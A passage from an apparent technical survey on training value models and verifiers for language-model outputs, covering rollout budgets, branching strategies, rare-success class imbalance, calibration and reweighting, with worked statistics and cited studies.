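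Even perfect scores can favor the wrong prefix, because they measure the chance of success if the generator continues without steering. For example, prefix C might lead to success 30% of the time with or without steering. Prefix D might succeed only 20% of the time without steering but 80% with it, because most of its failures come from one later mistake that the value model can easily detect. A system that compares the ordinary values would drop D. Keeping several prefixes reduces this risk, since D may survive until its advantage becomes visible.

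### Ranking candidates at the same point

Steering requires the value model to compare continuations of the same prefix. This is harder than telling a promising solution from a hopeless one, because the candidates share a problem and nearly all of their text. As with ranking attempts at one problem, a high overall AUC does not guarantee good choices.

In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of a single token affects a model's chance of success. They took 500 mathematics problems that Qwen3-1.7B solved in two to six of eight attempts and, in one solution to each, picked a point where the model was especially uncertain about the next token. For every token with a probability of at least 1% at that point, they sampled 128 continuations and recorded how many reached the right answer. The success rates of the best and worst tokens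 at the same point differed by an average of 7.3 percentage points.

The real differences are probably smaller, because even with 128 continuations, each estimate has a standard error of about 4.4 points when the success rate is near one half. If five tokens all had a true value of 0.5, the highest and lowest estimates would differ by about 10 points on average by chance. The noise is lower when success is very likely or very unlikely, so it may not explain the whole gap, but it must explain some of it.

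Steering gains little at a single token when the candidates have similar values. If their values have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the ideal rule raises the chance of success by 0.03²/0.5, or less than 0.2 points. In the worked example, the mean was 0.16 and the standard deviation was 22 points, so steering one token added 30 points.

The team then trained linear scorers on the generator's internal activations to predict which tokens had higher values. They considered only token pairs whose measured values differed by at least 8 points. The best scorer had an AUC of 58.7%, compared with 50.9% for the generator's own token probabilities and 50% for guessing. Choosing the scorer's top token lowered the success rate by 3.2 points relative to the best measured token, compared with 3.6 points for choosing at random. The team picked this scorer as the best of many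 layers and settings, which makes it look better than it is, but noise in the measured values makes any scorer look worse.

Weak preferences can still add up over an attempt. On 100 new problems, Yang and colleagues used a similar scorer to choose up to 64 uncertain tokens near the start of each solution. The success rate of the continuations rose from 50.2% to 54.5% (the 95% confidence interval for the gain was 0.6 to 8.3 points). Choosing at random from the same plausible tokens gave 51.8%, so the scorer's preferences may account for only part of the improvement. The scorer was also trained directly on differences between tokens at the same point, which suits this task better than the training of an ordinary outcome value model.

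#### A comparison from robotics

Experiments with robots show that researchers can easily overestimate the possible gain. A world action model controls a robot by producing a short series of movements, a prediction of the resulting scene and an estimate of value. In *How Much Can Best-of-N Help a World Action Model?*, Gao, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested such models in simulation, where they could restore exactly the same situation and try different movements.

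One test sampled 16 candidate movements at each of 84 points, let the robot continue once after each, and counted the best of the 16 outcomes. Success appeared to rise from 46.1% to 58.3%, but this method can overstate the benefit of choosing among candidates, because a candidate can succeed through luck later in the run. If all 16 candidates were identical and each had a 50% chance of success, at least one would almost always succeed, even though choosing among them could not help.

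The researchers therefore repeated the continuations. Selecting among candidate movements using three outcomes for each achieved only 9% of the apparent gain when they tested the selected movement on a fresh continuation. The candidates were nearly identical, leaving the robot's hand in positions only a few millimetres apart. The model's own value estimate had an AUC of 0.90 for judging situations, but using it to choose among the movements achieved just 6% of the apparent gain. On another benchmark, with 17 continuations per candidate, Gao and colleagues estimated that 24% to 52% of the same model's apparent gain was real.

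Larger differences between the candidates helped. When the team shifted the planned movement by roughly 2 to 10 centimetres in different directions, the possible improvement over the original plan reached about 16 points on one task. They then used outcomes from the same starting situations to train one scorer to predict when the original plan would fail and another to rank the alternatives. The system changed the plan only when the first scorer predicted failure. Success rose from 76.9% to 81.6% on new episodes of familiar tasks, and from 62.6% to 69.8% on unfamiliar tasks.

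Engineers can run the same check on a language model before they build a search, although text differs from robot movements in that a single word can change a solution's direction. They can sample several continuations from each of several candidate blocks, choose the best block using some of the outcomes, and measure its success rate on the remaining outcomes. If the chosen block does little better than a random one, the candidates are too alike or their differences are too small to detect with that many samples, and the computation may be better used on complete attempts.

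## How many rollouts training needs, and how to spread them

The size of a value model's training set depends on the number of problems, the number of rollouts per problem, and the number of continuations sampled from each chosen prefix. A budget of 10,000 labels could cover 10,000 problems with one rollout each, 100 problems with 100 rollouts each, or 1,000 problems with five chosen prefixes each and two continuations per prefix.

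Training on more problems helps the network score attempts at problems it has never seen. More rollouts per problem help it learn what distinguishes successful attempts at a problem from failed ones, not just which problems are easy. More continuations from a prefix make that prefix's label less noisy.

### More problems or more rollouts

Suppose the generator's success rate varies between problems, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and someone wants to estimate the mean. With n rollouts of each of M problems, the variance of the estimate is

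τ²/M + σ²/(Mn)

where τ² is the variance of the success rate between problems (here 0.09) and σ² is the average of p(1 − p) (here 0.16). A hundred rollouts of one problem give a variance of 0.0916, or a typical error of 30 percentage points. One rollout of each of 100 problems gives 0.0025, or 5 points. By this measure, 100 rollouts of one problem are worth fewer than three rollouts of separate problems, because they all share that problem's difficulty. Eight rollouts are already worth 2.3.

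The same applies to anything else that differs between problems. If 37 is the answer to one problem, a network trained on 100 attempts at it might learn that attempts mentioning 37 tend to succeed, which doesn't help it judge attempts at the next problem.

However, a single rollout per problem is a poor basis for learning to rank. The network never sees a success and a failure at the same problem, and it can lower its loss a long way just by recognising easy problems. The chance that n rollouts include both outcomes is

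1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

*TRACE* (Zou, Wang et al., 2026) uses this formula to decide how many rollouts to give each problem when training agents by reinforcement learning. The next table applies the formula to a budget of 800 rollouts on problems that the generator solves 16% of the time.

| Rollouts per problem | Problems | Typical error of each estimated success rate | Problems with no success | Problems with both outcomes |
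|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | 37 points | 672 | 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 26 points | 282 | 108 |
| 4 | 200 | 18 points | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 13 points | 25 | 75 |
| 16 | 50 | 9 points | 3 | 47 |
| 100 | 8 | 4 points | 0 | 8 |

With a total of 800 attempts, two or three rollouts per problem give the most problems with both outcomes. The number of success-failure pairs grows with more rollouts per problem, from about 108 at two to 750 at eight and 10,600 at 100, but those 10,600 pairs reuse the same 800 attempts and come from only eight problems. If new problems are easy to find, four to 16 rollouts of each is a reasonable starting point at this success rate. If the supply of problems is fixed, extra rollouts are the only way to get more labels from the same generator.

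### What a run of failures shows

The variance of an estimated success rate is p(1 − p)/n. For p = 16% and n = 8 it is 0.0168, and its square root is the typical error of 13 points in the table. Halving that error takes four times as many rollouts.

If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that n rollouts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.16 and eight rollouts, that chance is about 25%, so in a training set of 1,000 such problems, roughly 250 would look unsolvable.

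To find out how high the success rate could be after n straight failures, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solve for p. This gives a 95% upper bound:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 8 | 31% |
| 16 | 17% |
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% |

For large n the bound is close to 3/n. A problem with a success rate above the bound would fail all n rollouts less than 5% of the time. Among problems that do fail all n, the share below the bound can differ from 95%, because it also depends on how many easier problems the set contains.

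In *REIN*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) use 16 attempts to decide when a language model should learn to answer "I don't know". If all 16 fail, training rewards the model for declining to answer. They chose 16 as a compromise between reliability and compute, and note that 16 failures don't show that the success rate is zero.

A value model can be trained on much noisier estimates, because it learns from many problems at once and the errors on individual problems partly cancel. The noise matters more when engineers act on a single problem's results, for instance by dropping every problem that has no successful rollouts.

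### One continuation per prefix or several

An ordinary rollout supplies one continuation for each of its prefixes. Yu and colleagues proved that training averages the labels of rollouts that share a prefix, but rollouts soon diverge. If every step offered two equally likely choices, 100 rollouts would average 50 per prefix after one step, about three after five steps and fewer than one after seven. From then on, most prefixes in the data have only one noisy label, so the network has to rely on the labels of similar prefixes.

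The alternative is to sample k continuations from the same prefix and train on their average, ȳ. The averaging itself adds no information. If the network's score for the prefix is v and the separate labels are y₁ to y_k, then

Σ(v − yᵢ)² = k(v − ȳ)² + Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

The last term doesn't depend on v, so training on k separate labels gives the same gradient as training on their average with weight k. The same is true of cross-entropy. The choice that matters is whether to start the next continuation from a prefix that already has a label or from a new one.

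As a simplified example, suppose the network treats a group of prefixes alike, their true values v have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the average of v(1 − v) is 0.16. The group's average score then has a typical error of 4.1 points with one continuation from each of 100 prefixes, and 5.1 points with ten continuations from each of ten prefixes. The error is larger in the second case because repeating continuations reduces only the randomness in how the generator continues each prefix, while adding prefixes also reduces the randomness in which prefixes enter the training set.

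This assumes that prefixes are free. If writing a new prefix costs c₀ and each continuation costs c₁, the best number of continuations per prefix is

k = √(σ²c₀ / (τ²c₁))

where τ² is now the variance of the true values within the group and σ² is the average of v(1 − v). If a prefix costs as much as a continuation, the example gives k = 4. If the prefixes come from attempts that already exist, c₀ is close to zero and one continuation per prefix is best.

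*Rewarding Progress* (2024) tested this choice by sampling complete "seed" attempts, then extra continuations from each prefix in them, and varying the ratio between the two as the total dataset grew. Search worked better with a larger share of seed attempts when the budget was small, and with a larger share of continuations per prefix when it was large. This pattern makes sense if additional seeds eventually resemble those already in the set, leaving label noise as the main source of error.

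The crossover may come later for an ordinary value model. The scorers in that experiment learned to predict how much each step changed the chance of success, and the labels for that come from subtracting one noisy estimate from another. If two prefixes have values near 0.5 and four continuations each, each estimate is typically off by 25 percentage points and the difference by 35. A value model predicts the chance itself, so its labels are less noisy from the same number of continuations. The experiment also tested only one 9-billion-parameter generator on competition mathematics.

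Checking a value model's score for a particular prefix still takes many continuations from that prefix. Sampling 100 gives an estimate within about 5 percentage points of the true value.

### Branching from random points

Wang and colleagues built their training set almost entirely from new continuations of existing text. They began with 94,000 mathematics problems and removed those that were unsolvable, ambiguous or impossible to check automatically, which left about 50,000. For each one they did the following:

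1. Sample 14 attempts, called starts, from four related models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters.
2. Cut each start at four random points.
3. Have the 1.5-billion-parameter generator write one continuation from each cut and label the finished answer.

This gave 56 labels per problem and 2.8 million in total. The team then dropped the roughly 10% of problems with no successes, leaving 2.5 million labels on 45,000 problems. By the bound above, a problem with 56 failures could still have an average success rate of up to about 5% from those starting points.

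Cutting each start four times yields four labels per start. If the cuts fall halfway on average and each new ending is about as long as the part it replaces, 14 starts and 56 endings take about as much text as 42 complete attempts. The starts by larger models take more compute per token, but they include lines of reasoning that the small generator would rarely begin by itself. A value model that will guide a search may have to score such prefixes, since the search keeps unusually good ones.

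Wang and colleagues suggest taking more of the cut points from the early and middle parts of an attempt, where the outcome may be harder to predict. They describe the number of starts and cuts as adjustable, but don't report a comparison with other numbers.

#### Averaging over a tree

When the generator itself wrote the start, a continuation from a late cut is also evidence about the earlier prefixes. The attempts then form a tree, with the prompt at the root and finished attempts at the ends of the branches. Zou and colleagues use such trees to train a network that predicts success from a prefix. The target for each prefix is the share of finished attempts below it that succeeded:

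V̂(s) = Σ n_c V̂(c) / Σ n_c

where the sum runs over the branches c that leave the prefix s, and n_c is the number of finished attempts on each. If one attempt failed and two new continuations from its midpoint gave one success and one failure, the target at the midpoint is 1/3. A single rollout would have given 0.

Random branching keeps these averages fair because it doesn't favour any kind of prefix, but selective branching can distort them. In the earlier example with steps A and B, 16 of 100 rollouts succeeded. Suppose engineers now add 100 continuations after step B, the rarer but better step, and 60 succeed. Pooling all 200 attempts gives the prompt a target of 76/200, or 0.38, though the true value is still 0.16. To correct this, they would weight each first step's success rate by how often the generator chose that step in the original rollouts.

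*TRACE* deliberately favours branching from prefixes where a new continuation is likely to reverse the original outcome. If an attempt failed from a prefix with a predicted value of 0.6, the chance that at least one of two new continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.4², or 84%. At a predicted value of 0.05, it is only about 10%. Selective branching produces more contrasts between success and failure for reinforcement learning, and *TRACE* uses the predictor only to choose where to sample next. Random branching is safer for training a value model whose scores should be probabilities.

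*ReST-RL* (Zhoubian, Zhang and Tang, 2025) also trains a value model on trees, with a fixed generator and one line of text per step. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which returns to promising branches over many rounds and updates the estimates as results arrive. Because the search samples good branches more often, a plain average of its outcomes can be too high, for the same reason as in the example.

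Zou and colleagues also compared two ways of dividing the same rollout budget on questions that require several searches. They counted each continuation as half a rollout, so a broader set of 1,024 complete rollouts with two continuations each used the same budget as a deeper set of 512 with six each. With random branching, the trained agent's average accuracy was 49.5% for the broader set and 49.4% for the deeper one. With selective branching, it was 50.6% and 50.3%. These differences are tiny, and they come from training an agent, not a scorer for a frozen agent. The broader sets had clearly more problems with both passes and failures, 42.8% compared with 37.7% under random branching.

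### What researchers have varied

Most published counts are choices that worked, and few teams tested alternatives. The table separates the two.

| Study | Problems | Sampling | What the team varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | About 7,500 | 100 attempts per problem | Problems, not attempts per problem |
| Lightman and colleagues, large model | About 12,000 | 100 attempts per problem | Neither |
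| Lightman and colleagues, small models | Fixed set | 1 to 200 attempts per problem | Attempts per problem |
| Wang and colleagues | 45,000 | 14 starts, 4 cuts each, 1 continuation per cut | Neither |
| *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* | 56 to 448 | 64 attempts per problem | Problems |
| *Rewarding Progress* | Competition mathematics | Seed attempts plus continuations | The ratio between them |

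Cobbe and colleagues labelled 100 attempts per problem, roughly 750,000 in total, which is not evidence that a value model needs that many per problem. Their verifier lost its advantage when there were few training problems, but each problem still had 100 attempts, so the total number of attempts fell too.

Lightman and colleagues varied the number of solutions per problem. They sampled between 1 and 200 from a small generator, trained scorers on each set, and tested how well each scorer picked from 500 solutions. Training on a large number of outcome labels gave results similar to training on a small number of step labels. Because the problems stayed the same, sampling more solutions per problem also increased the total budget, so the experiment doesn't show how best to divide a fixed budget between problems and solutions. They did not establish how many different problems are necessary,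 but they were worried enough about overfitting to move 4,500 problems from the MATH test set into the training set of 7,500.

A small scorer may need few training problems. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* trained a two-layer network on a frozen generator's hidden states and measured its Brier score on AIME problems. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between predictions and outcomes, so lower is better.

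| Training problems | Attempts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 56 | 3,584 | 0.0833 |
| 112 | 7,168 | 0.0821 |
| 224 | 14,336 | 0.0809 |
| 448 | 28,672 | 0.0812 |

Gains stopped at 224 problems, and even the first fourfold increase improved the score by only 3%. Some of these small changes could be due to chance, since a related scorer's Brier score varied by about 0.003 between training runs in another experiment on the same problems. The plateau also applies only to a small network on frozen layers. That network has far fewer weights to adjust than the full language model Wang and colleagues trained, so their 2.5 million labels and this team's 14,000 could both be sensible amounts.

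### Choosing which attempts to label

Instead of labelling a random sample, engineers can look for the attempts most likely to teach the scorer something. Lightman and colleagues looked for convincing wrong answers, meaning solutions that a current scorer rated highly although their final answer was wrong. They tested the idea with small scorers trained on step labels, which a large scorer supplied in place of human graders:

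1. Train a preliminary scorer on one solution per problem.
2. Use it to score 1,000 solutions per problem.
3. Fill 80% of the new training set with the highest-scoring wrong answers, and the rest with the highest-scoring solutions that remain, right or wrong.
4. Label the selected solutions step by step and train a new scorer on them.

They estimated from the slopes of the two performance curves that selection made each label about 2.6 times as useful as random sampling did. The advantage seemed to shrink at 200 solutions per problem, perhaps because selection then took a fifth of the available pool and was therefore less selective. Retraining the preliminary scorer during data collection was unstable and brought no improvement.

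This saving matters when people have to grade every step. It matters much less when a program can label outcomes with little effort, because the method still has to generate 1,000 solutions per problem. Even at 200 labels per problem, it generates five solutions for every one it uses. A team that has already generated 1,000 solutions and labeled them automatically could train on all of them.

Selecting mostly wrong answers would also make a value model's scores too low. In the main part of the data that Lightman and colleagues collected for human grading, only 13.2% of solutions reached the correct answer. They thought it would be a mistake to train an outcome-based scorer on that set alone. A scorer trained on that set plus randomly sampled solutions was no better than one trained only on random samples. We therefore shouldn't expect the 2.6-fold gain from pass/fail labels.

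### Testing the split on one's own data

Engineers can use their existing attempts to test whether the number of problems or the number of attempts per problem limits their value model. Suppose they have 16 attempts at each of 2,000 problems. They can train one model on all 2,000 problems with eight attempts each, and another on 1,000 problems with all 16. Both use 16,000 attempts, so the training sets differ only in how the attempts are spread. Engineers should then compare how well the models select among attempts at problems neither has seen, and repeat the test with different random halves to see how much the results vary by chance.

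The next batch of computation should go to new problems if the model trained on more problems does better, and to more attempts at the existing problems if the other model does better. Training a third model on all 32,000 attempts shows whether collecting more attempts is worthwhile at all.

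## When success is rare

Engineers use the term class imbalance for three different situations. The generator may succeed so rarely that the training set contains few successes in total. Many problems may have no successes to compare with their failures. Or the base rate of success may be low, so that only a small share of the labels are 1, although the set is large enough to contain thousands of them. The first two make a value model worse. A low base rate does little harm by itself, and some popular remedies for it damage the scores.

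The overall success rate is a poor guide to which difficulty an engineer faces. Suppose two training sets each have 50 rollouts of each of 1,000 problems and a success rate of 2%, or 1,000 successes. In the first, the generator has a 2% chance of solving any problem on each attempt, and about 636 problems have both successes and failures. In the second, it always solves 20 problems and never solves the other 980. No problem in the second set has both labels, so a network can learn from it which problems are easy but not how to rank attempts at the same problem.

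### The number of successes

The proof that training on copied labels yields the probability of success holds however rare success is, so with unlimited data a low success rate doesn't bias the estimates.

With limited data, the successes run out first. Suppose half of all successful attempts check their answer by substitution, but only a quarter of failed ones do. Checking then triples the odds of success, and a network has to discover this from examples. The variance of the logarithm of the estimated odds ratio is roughly

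1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d

where a and b are the numbers of successes with and without the check, and c and d are the same for failures. The table shows the range in which 95% of estimates would fall if all attempts were independent.

| Successes | Failures | Estimated odds ratio (true value 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 1.96 to 4.58 |
| 200 | 1,000 | 2.20 to 4.10 |
| 200 | 9,800 | 2.27 to 3.97 |
| 200 | 19,600 | 2.27 to 3.97 |
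| 400 | 9,800 | 2.45 to 3.67 |

Doubling the failures from 9,800 to 19,600 barely changes the range, because 1/c and 1/d are already tiny. Doubling the successes clearly narrows it. Cutting the failures to 200 to balance the set discards useful information, but keeping five failures per success preserves most of it.

*Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (2020) showed that when successes are rare, the error in a logistic regression's estimated parameters shrinks in proportion to 1/√N₁, where N₁ is the number of successes, regardless of the total number of examples. Wang, Zhang and Wang (2021) proved a more general version in *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data*. Their proof also covers the rest of the table. Discarding failures doesn't increase the variance of the estimates in the limit as long as the remaining failures far outnumber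 the successes, but cutting them to a similar number does.

These theorems assume a model of the right form with a fixed number of parameters, and a fine-tuned language model doesn't fit that assumption. They also assume independent examples, and 200 successes on five problems are much less useful than 200 successes spread across 200 problems. Still, the theorems suggest checking the number of successes before the success rate. Lightman and colleagues sampled uniformly from their generator and did not rebalance their outcome labels. With 100 attempts at each of about 12,000 problems, even a 2% success rate would have given them about 24,000 successes.

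### Settling on failure

At a 2% success rate, a network can reach a low loss while learning nothing about the attempts. Always predicting 0 gives a mean squared error of 0.0200, and always predicting 0.02 gives 0.0196. A useful scorer might give a high score to 90% of successes and 5% of failures, and a low score to the rest. When calibrated, the high score is 0.27 and the low score is 0.002, and the error is 0.0152, only 0.0044 below that of the best constant. At a 50% success rate, a calibrated scorer with the same two rates would cut the error from 0.25 to 0.07.

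A signal this weak can get lost in the noise between training batches. With 32 attempts per batch, more than half of the batches contain no successes. Larger batches help, and so does using cross-entropy. With cross-entropy, the same scorer lowers the loss from 0.098 to 0.053, a much larger proportional reduction.

A collapsed network gives successes and failures on held-out problems nearly the same score. Scores that never exceed 0.5 don't prove collapse, since the useful scorer described above never exceeds 0.27.

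Ren, Salamatian and colleagues (2026) warn of this collapse in *V-VLAPS*, a robotics paper in which they trained a small value network on the hidden states of a frozen control model. Their targets were more skewed than pass/fail labels because the team reduced a successful run's target by 1% for each remaining decision step, so a state 230 steps before success had a target below 0.1. The team sorted the targets into ten equal ranges and discarded examples from the lowest range until it held as many as the other nine combined. An outcome value model that copies the full label to every token avoids the skew caused by discounting.

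#### Verifiers trained by reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can produce a more complete collapse. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, trained language models to write a critique of a mathematical solution and end it with "True" or "False", rewarding verdicts that matched the label. When about 75% of the solutions were wrong, the models quickly drifted towards answering "False" to everything. Sampling equal numbers of right and wrong solutions solved the problem.

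This reward behaves like the absolute error discussed earlier, which pushes scores to 0 or 1. If a solution has a 40% chance of being right, always answering "False" earns the most, so the model isn't rewarded for expressing the 40%. The model also can't easily recover from always answering "False", because this kind of training compares several verdicts on the same solution. If all of them are "False", they earn the same reward and provide no signal for changing the model. A value model trained with cross-entropy avoids this problem because each success pushes a score near 0 upward almost as strongly as possible.

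*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar failure. In a comparison system without balanced sampling, the verifier ended up rejecting almost every solution, correct or wrong. The system with balanced sampling remained stable, but it also used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, so balancing may not fully explain the difference.

### Measuring a scorer at a 2% success rate

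Accuracy, the share of attempts that a scorer puts on the right side of a cut-off, is the most misleading measure. The table compares four scorers on a set of attempts, 2% of which succeed. The third and fourth rank attempts equally well, but the fourth was trained on equal numbers of successes and failures.

| Scorer | Scores it gives | Accuracy at a cut-off of 0.5 | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
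| Always 0 | 0 | 98.0% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Always the base rate | 0.02 | 98.0% | 0.50 | 0 |
| Useful, calibrated | 0.002 or 0.27 | 98.0% | 0.93 | 0 |
| Useful, balanced training | 0.10 or 0.95 | 94.9% | 0.93 | 0.13 |

The first three scorers have equal accuracy, and the fourth has the lowest. AUC separates the useful scorers from the useless ones. It doesn't depend on the base rate, so it is convenient for comparing test sets, but it doesn't show how many accepted attempts are wrong. A precision-recall curve does, by plotting precision (the share of accepted attempts that succeed) against recall (the share of successes that the scorer accepts) at each cut-off. Both useful scorers can reach 90% recall with 27% precision. At a 50% success rate, equally capable scorers would have 95% precision at the same recall. Random guessing gives a precision equal to the base rate, which is 2% here, so 27%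 is a large improvement.

Calibration error compares scores with outcomes. The usual version sorts attempts into bins by score and computes

Σ (n_b/n) |average score in b − success rate in b|

where n_b is the number of attempts in bin b. It exposes the fourth scorer, but it also gives a perfect result to the scorer that always predicts the base rate. When success is rare, ten bins of equal width are too coarse as well, because most attempts land in the lowest one, where scores of 0.002 and 0.08 look alike. Bins with equal numbers of attempts work better. None of these measures separates ranking within a problem from recognising easy problems, so engineers still need the within-problem AUC.

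Accuracy also misleads when success is common. Hu and Chong tested verifiers on 43,445 attempts by a coding agent, 66.2% of which had succeeded. Their fine-tuned verifier was right 65.6% of the time, so always predicting success would have been slightly more accurate. But it correctly identified 67% of the successes and 62% of the failures, so it could distinguish them better than chance. Their untrained model accepted almost everything and identified only 0.3% of the failures. After reinforcement learning on balanced data, accuracy reached 78%, with 85% of successes and 64% of failures identified.

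### Reweighting and resampling

Reweighting multiplies the loss on every success by a factor w. If k of the n rollouts through a prefix succeed, the best score then changes from k/n to

wk / (wk + n − k)

so the odds of success, k/(n − k), become w times as large. Repeating every success w times has the same effect, and so does keeping only one in w failures at random. At a 2% success rate, w = 49 balances the two labels. The three methods have the same ideal scores but differ in the data behind them. Discarding failures loses information, though it saves computation. Repeating successes adds no information and makes them easier to memorise. Reweighting keeps all the data, but a few heavily weighted examples can make training unstable.

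#### Restoring the probabilities

Because all the odds change by the same factor, one multiplication undoes the change:

true odds = trained odds × (true base odds / training base odds)

A score of 0.9 has odds of 9. The base odds are 1 in a balanced training set but 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204, in reality. The true odds are therefore 9 × 0.0204 = 0.184, a probability of about 16%.

| Score after balanced training | Probability when 2% of attempts succeed |
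|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2% |
| 0.9 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 67% |
| 0.999 | 95% |

Best-of-N works without the correction because the order of the scores stays the same, but other uses work less well. In the earlier example, step A had a value of 0.05, step B had a value of 0.60, and 16% of rollouts succeeded. Balanced training would change the scores to 0.22 for A and 0.89 for B. Steering in proportion to these scores would choose B 51% of the time instead of 75%, which would lower the success rate from 46% to 33%.

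Medical statisticians have measured the same distortion. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using data from 3,369 women, about 20% of whom had malignant tumours. Balancing the training set left the AUC at 0.79 to 0.80 but made the predicted risks much too high. Correcting them meant lowering their log odds by 1.32 to 1.50. The formula above implies a shift of 1.44 for this training set, so it accounts for nearly all of the error. Balancing helped the models catch more malignant tumours at a cut-off of 0.5, but lowering the cut-off to 0.19 without balancing had a similar effect.

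The team simulated event rates of 30%, 10% and 1%. No form of balancing improved the median AUC, and discarding non-events often lowered it. The models were logistic regressions with at most 24 inputs, so the result may not hold for large networks. *Development of a Machine Learning-Based Predictive Model and Clinically Oriented Web Application*, a 2026 paper on deaths after heart surgery, describes later work in which resampling raised the apparent AUC of some machine-learning methods but often made them predict too many events.

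#### When one factor is not enough

The correction assumes that, among attempts with the same label, the engineers chose at random which to keep. If they instead balance each problem separately, the correction factor differs between problems. Problems with success rates of 1% and 40% both end up with 50% successes, so the network can no longer learn which is harder. Undoing this for a new problem would require its success rate, which nobody knows yet. Hu and Chong's procedure has a milder version of this difficulty. They kept all the failures left for reinforcement learning and added successes in rotation across software issues until the labels balanced. This covers many issues, but no single factor recovers the probabilities.

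If engineers know each attempt's chance of being kept, they can make the correction during training. Wang, Zhang and Wang keep every success and keep a failure x with probability π(x). They add −log π(x) to the model's raw output during training and omit it when using the model. They prove that this is at least as precise as weighting each kept failure by 1/π(x). Engineers can also keep more of the failures that a preliminary scorer rated highly, which are more informative, without inflating the final scores.

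The simplest safeguard is to set aside a random, unbalanced and unfiltered sample of attempts and use it to adjust the model's scores. If balancing was the only distortion, fitting one number, a shift in log odds, is enough. The sample must still be large enough to contain successes. At a 2% success rate, 5,000 independent attempts include about 100 successes, enough to estimate the base rate to within roughly 0.4 percentage points.

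### How many failures to keep

Two experiments seem to support opposite conclusions about failures in the training data. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of successes to failures among a fixed number of training attempts. Their scorer reads a coding agent's whole session and answers yes or no, and the score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". They tested it on 32 attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task by two generators, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max. With one attempt per task, Flash solves 51.6% of the tasks and Max solves 67.0%.

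| Successes to failures in training | AUC: Flash | AUC: Max | Calibration error: Flash | Calibration error: Max | Best-of-32: Flash | Best-of-32: Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 0.080 | 0.121 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 0.132 | 0.157 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 0.235 | 0.371 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 0.185 | 0.299 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
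| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.541 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The 2:1 ratio did best on every measure except best-of-32 for Max. But the AUC barely depended on the ratio, even though the 1:8 set had only a sixth as many successes as the 2:1 set. The differences in best-of-32 were also small, since one percentage point is five tasks. Only calibration changed a lot, and the base rates explain much of that. In the 2:1 set, 67% of attempts were successes, the same as Max's success rate. In the 1:8 set, 11% were, which is 56 points below Max's rate and close to the calibration error of 0.541. Base rates don't explain everything, because 1:4 was better calibrated than 1:2, and Flash's success rate is closer to that of the 1:1 set.

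The experiment therefore supports training at a base rate close to the one in use, or correcting the odds afterwards, but it doesn't establish 2:1 as a general rule. For a generator that succeeds 2% of the time, 2:1 training would inflate the odds 98-fold, so a score of 0.9 would mean a success probability of about 8%.

Shum and colleagues also varied the size of the training set. With 500 attempts, the calibration error was 0.481, about seven times as high as with 100,000. Selection among attempts improved as the training set grew to about 25,000 attempts, but little after that. With fewer than 5,000, selection could get worse as the number of candidates grew. These training sets had plenty of successes, but at a 2% success rate, 25,000 attempts would contain only 500 successes, so an engineer should expect to need more attempts.

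Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, varied the number of negative examples while holding the number of positives fixed. They trained small classifiers on language models' hidden states to detect spam emails and dishonest answers. One version used equal numbers of positives and negatives, and the other used every available negative (1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty). With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUC of the five best classifiers by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007.

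The odds-ratio formula fits this pattern. Adding failures to a balanced set reduces the error by about the same proportion at any number of successes, but with 100 successes on an easy task, little error remains. The benefit may also be limited to certain kinds of data. On text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives changed the AUC by +0.012 with few positives and −0.011 with more, and in both cases the classifiers caught fewer spam messages at a low false-alarm rate.

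Shum and colleagues held the total number of examples fixed, so each added failure displaced a success. Tyagi and Heimersheim added negatives without removing positives. They also trained their linear classifiers with a weighted loss that gave the two labels equal total influence, so the extra negatives didn't dominate. Their test sets were half positive, so the experiment couldn't show whether the scores were calibrated at a realistic base rate. Like Tyagi and Heimersheim, an engineer who already has 200 successes and 9,800 failures can keep all the failures without giving up any successes, and should do so if there is enough compute to train on them.

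### Problems with only one label

When every rollout on a problem fails, the network has no success on that problem to compare with the failures. The failures still teach it what a hard problem looks like, and relying on that can be a harmful shortcut.

Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, tested the effect of removing such problems. They sampled 16 solutions to each of many competition problems and used reinforcement learning to train a language model to reason about a solution and judge it right or wrong. They left out problems whose solutions were all right or all wrong, because the model could earn full reward on these by judging the problem's difficulty without checking the work. Training with this filter raised the accuracy of the model's verdicts on AIME 2024 solutions from 62.5% to 94.5%. Accuracy was lower without the filter, and the gap widened during training. The 94.5% figure is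 somewhat optimistic because they also used AIME 2024 to pick the best version of the model.

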